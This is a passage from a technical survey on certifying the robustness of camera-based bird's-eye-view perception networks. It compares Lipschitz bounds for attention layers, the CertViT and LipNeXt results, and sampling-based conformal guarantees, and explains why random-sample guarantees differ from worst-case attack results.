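Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, found a tighter limit on how fast softmax can change. If p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights, the rate is at most

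p₁ (1 − p₁ + p₂)

This reaches its maximum of 1/2 when two tokens share all the attention equally. It is close to zero when one token receives nearly all the attention or when many tokens share it evenly. On ViT-L, a large image classifier with 196 tokens, the limit was on average only 3.5 per cent above the true rate.

The result looks promising for PETR. In the truck example, each of the truck's tokens has a weight of about 0.02, so the limit is also about 0.02, 25 times lower than the general limit of 1/2. But the bound for the whole attention step multiplies this limit by the square of the token matrix's norm, which can grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

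The bound also describes the rate of change at only one input, whereas a certificate needs the highest rate anywhere in the ball. Yudin and colleagues report no certified accuracy. They used the bound as a training penalty, which raised a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100 under a strong attack at 2/255 from 2.1 to 3.6 per cent but lowered its accuracy on unchanged images from 91.1 to 88.8 per cent.

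### Why multiplying over layers weakens the bound

The simplest bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' constants. It is loose because different layers stretch inputs in different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, although together they leave every input unchanged. For 12 such pairs, the product is about 17 million, while the true constant is still 1.

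Residual additions have a similar effect. If a step has a constant of 1, adding its input to its output raises the bound to 2. Six decoder layers with three residual additions each would give a bound of 2¹⁸, or about 262,000.

*CertViT* (Gupta and Verma, 2023) applies a product bound to pre-trained vision transformers. It first replaces dot-product attention with a version that compares queries and keys by distance. This version has a Lipschitz constant if queries and keys share a matrix. The method then shrinks each layer's weights while keeping its outputs close to the originals, and fine-tunes the network to recover accuracy. The table gives results for ℓ2 changes of up to 36/255, or about 0.14.

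| Network and dataset | Bound before | Bound after | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ViT, CIFAR-10 | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 9.1 | 75.1% | 42.7% | 33.1% |
| ViT-Tiny, ImageNet | 2 × 10²⁷ | 10.9 | 57.9% | 32.4% | 21.7% |
| ViT-Small, ImageNet | 1 × 10²⁸ | 72.9 | 69.2% | 51.3% | 0% |
| Swin-Tiny, ImageNet | 7 × 10²⁸ | 484 | 65.8% | 22.8% | 0% |
| ViT-Large, ImageNet | 2 × 10³⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁹ | 77.8% | 74.8% | 0% |

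ViT-Tiny, with 5.2 million parameters, is far larger than the transformers in the verification competition, but Gupta and Verma certified only the two smallest of their 14 ImageNet networks. A certificate at this radius requires a margin of 2.2 for ViT-Tiny, 14.6 for ViT-Small and about 340 million for ViT-Large. ViT-Large classified 74.8 per cent of images correctly under attack, so its certified rate of zero probably comes mostly from the loose bound.

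### ImageNet-size networks without attention

More recent work avoids loose products of Lipschitz constants by using orthogonal matrices, which leave the length of every vector unchanged. Each matrix has a constant of exactly 1, so the bound stays tight however many are multiplied together, but attention does not fit this scheme.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) therefore remove self-attention. Their network shifts some of each position's features to neighbouring positions, which preserves lengths, and mixes the features with orthogonal matrices. They also prove that a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if it is such a shift, possibly with the sign reversed. *LipShiFT* (2025) also replaces self-attention with shifts.

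Hu and colleagues trained ImageNet models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, the share of images both classified correctly and certified was up to 8 percentage points higher than for earlier Lipschitz networks. This kind of certificate evidently works for large networks, but standard attention is still an obstacle to it.

### Lipschitz bounds and the view transformation

A BEV network could use such a design for its image backbone if its developers retrained it from scratch. The view transformation is harder.

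With fixed-position sampling, the view transformation is a single matrix, and its exact Lipschitz constant is the matrix's largest singular value. With predicted depth, the depth weights multiply the features, so no global constant exists, but a local one does if the feature vectors have bounded length. A change of length r in the depth scores moves the weights by at most r/2, by Yudin and colleagues' result, and therefore moves the weighted copies of a feature vector by at most r/2 times that vector's length.

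Adding up the copies in each grid cell stretches changes further. If a cell receives n copies that all change the same way, the length of the change grows by a factor of √n. A BEVDet-Tiny cell 5 metres from the car receives about 86 copies, so this step has a constant of at least 9.3, which alone would divide the certified radius by 9.3 in a product bound.

PETR's attention has 4,224 image tokens, while ViT-L has 196. If the square-root rule carries over to attention between object queries and image tokens, PETR's worst-case Lipschitz constant is 4.6 times as large. In BEVFormer's deformable attention, the difference between neighbouring features determines how fast the sampled value changes with position, so bounded features would allow a local bound. StreamPETR's selection of 256 queries has no Lipschitz constant because it is discontinuous. Lift-Splat-Shoot also has none when the calibration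 varies.

Input size is also a problem. To cover a change of 1/255 in every value of six 256 × 704 images, an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of √3,244,032/255, or about 7.1. A radius of 1, which is large by the standards of ImageNet certificates, would cover changes of only 0.14/255 per value. Lipschitz certificates suit small patches better, because a change to a few pixels has a much smaller ℓ2 norm.

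### Guarantees from sampling

Probabilistic methods treat the network as a black box, so the view transformation causes no difficulty. Conformal prediction, for example, needs only a way to draw random inputs from the allowed set.

Suppose a property has a single margin, which is measured on 999 random inputs. If one more input comes from the same distribution, each of the 1,000 margins is equally likely to be the smallest. The new margin therefore has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being below the smallest of the first 999. If that minimum is positive, the new input satisfies the property with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent.

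*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) describes a version for networks with many outputs:

1. Run the network on one set of random inputs, and use the outputs to choose the centre and proportions of a box.
2. Run it on a second set of m inputs and give each one a score that measures how far its output lies from the centre.
3. Sort these scores and enlarge the box until it reaches the score in position k.
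4. A new output from the same distribution then lies in the box with a probability of at least k/(m + 1).

One box can cover all 80,000 outputs of a BEV map head. Almost all the computation is running the network, so 1,000 runs at a tenth of a second each would take 100 seconds.

In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) include this kind of analysis in the verification tool NNV, alongside its sound methods. They apply it to large networks that label every pixel of a lung X-ray, a task that, like BEV mapping, has many outputs. NNV's listed layers include convolutions and batch normalization but not attention, softmax or layer normalization, so sampling is probably the only way to analyze PETR with the tool. NNV's entry in the 2025 competition already included a conformal method, which Kaulen and colleagues note provides only probabilistic guarantees.

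### What a sampled guarantee means

The guarantee covers random inputs, which can behave very differently from the worst one. Suppose a margin depends linearly and equally on 3.2 million pixel values. An attacker can move every pixel in the harmful direction, whereas random changes mostly cancel. If each change is uniform between −ε and ε, the largest possible drop in the margin is about 3,120 times its standard deviation. Even if an attack could lower the margin by 100 times its original value, 999 random samples would almost certainly include no failures.

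Sampling could therefore give a detector a 99.9 per cent guarantee at 1/255 even though a gradient attack at the same radius removes nearly all of its detections. Both results would be correct, because sampling tests the detector against random camera noise, while the attack searches for the worst image within the radius.

The probability also depends on the samples. If 0.3 per cent of the allowed inputs broke the property, 999 random draws would miss all of them about 5 per cent of the time. And 99.9 per cent is not a high standard for driving, since it would allow 36 failures an hour at ten frames per second with a new disturbance in every frame.

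Randomized smoothing also gives a probabilistic guarantee. It adds noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote over the network's predictions, but the guarantee covers this voting classifier rather than the original network.

Conformal guarantees are most useful when the disturbance is random and engineers can measure its distribution. Calibration error in Lift-Splat-Shoot fits this description, and sampling works even when points cross from one grid cell to another. A developer could draw 999 calibration errors from factory measurements and check that a parked van stays on the map every time. The result would apply only to that scene, and only while cameras on the road have the same errors as those measured in the factory.
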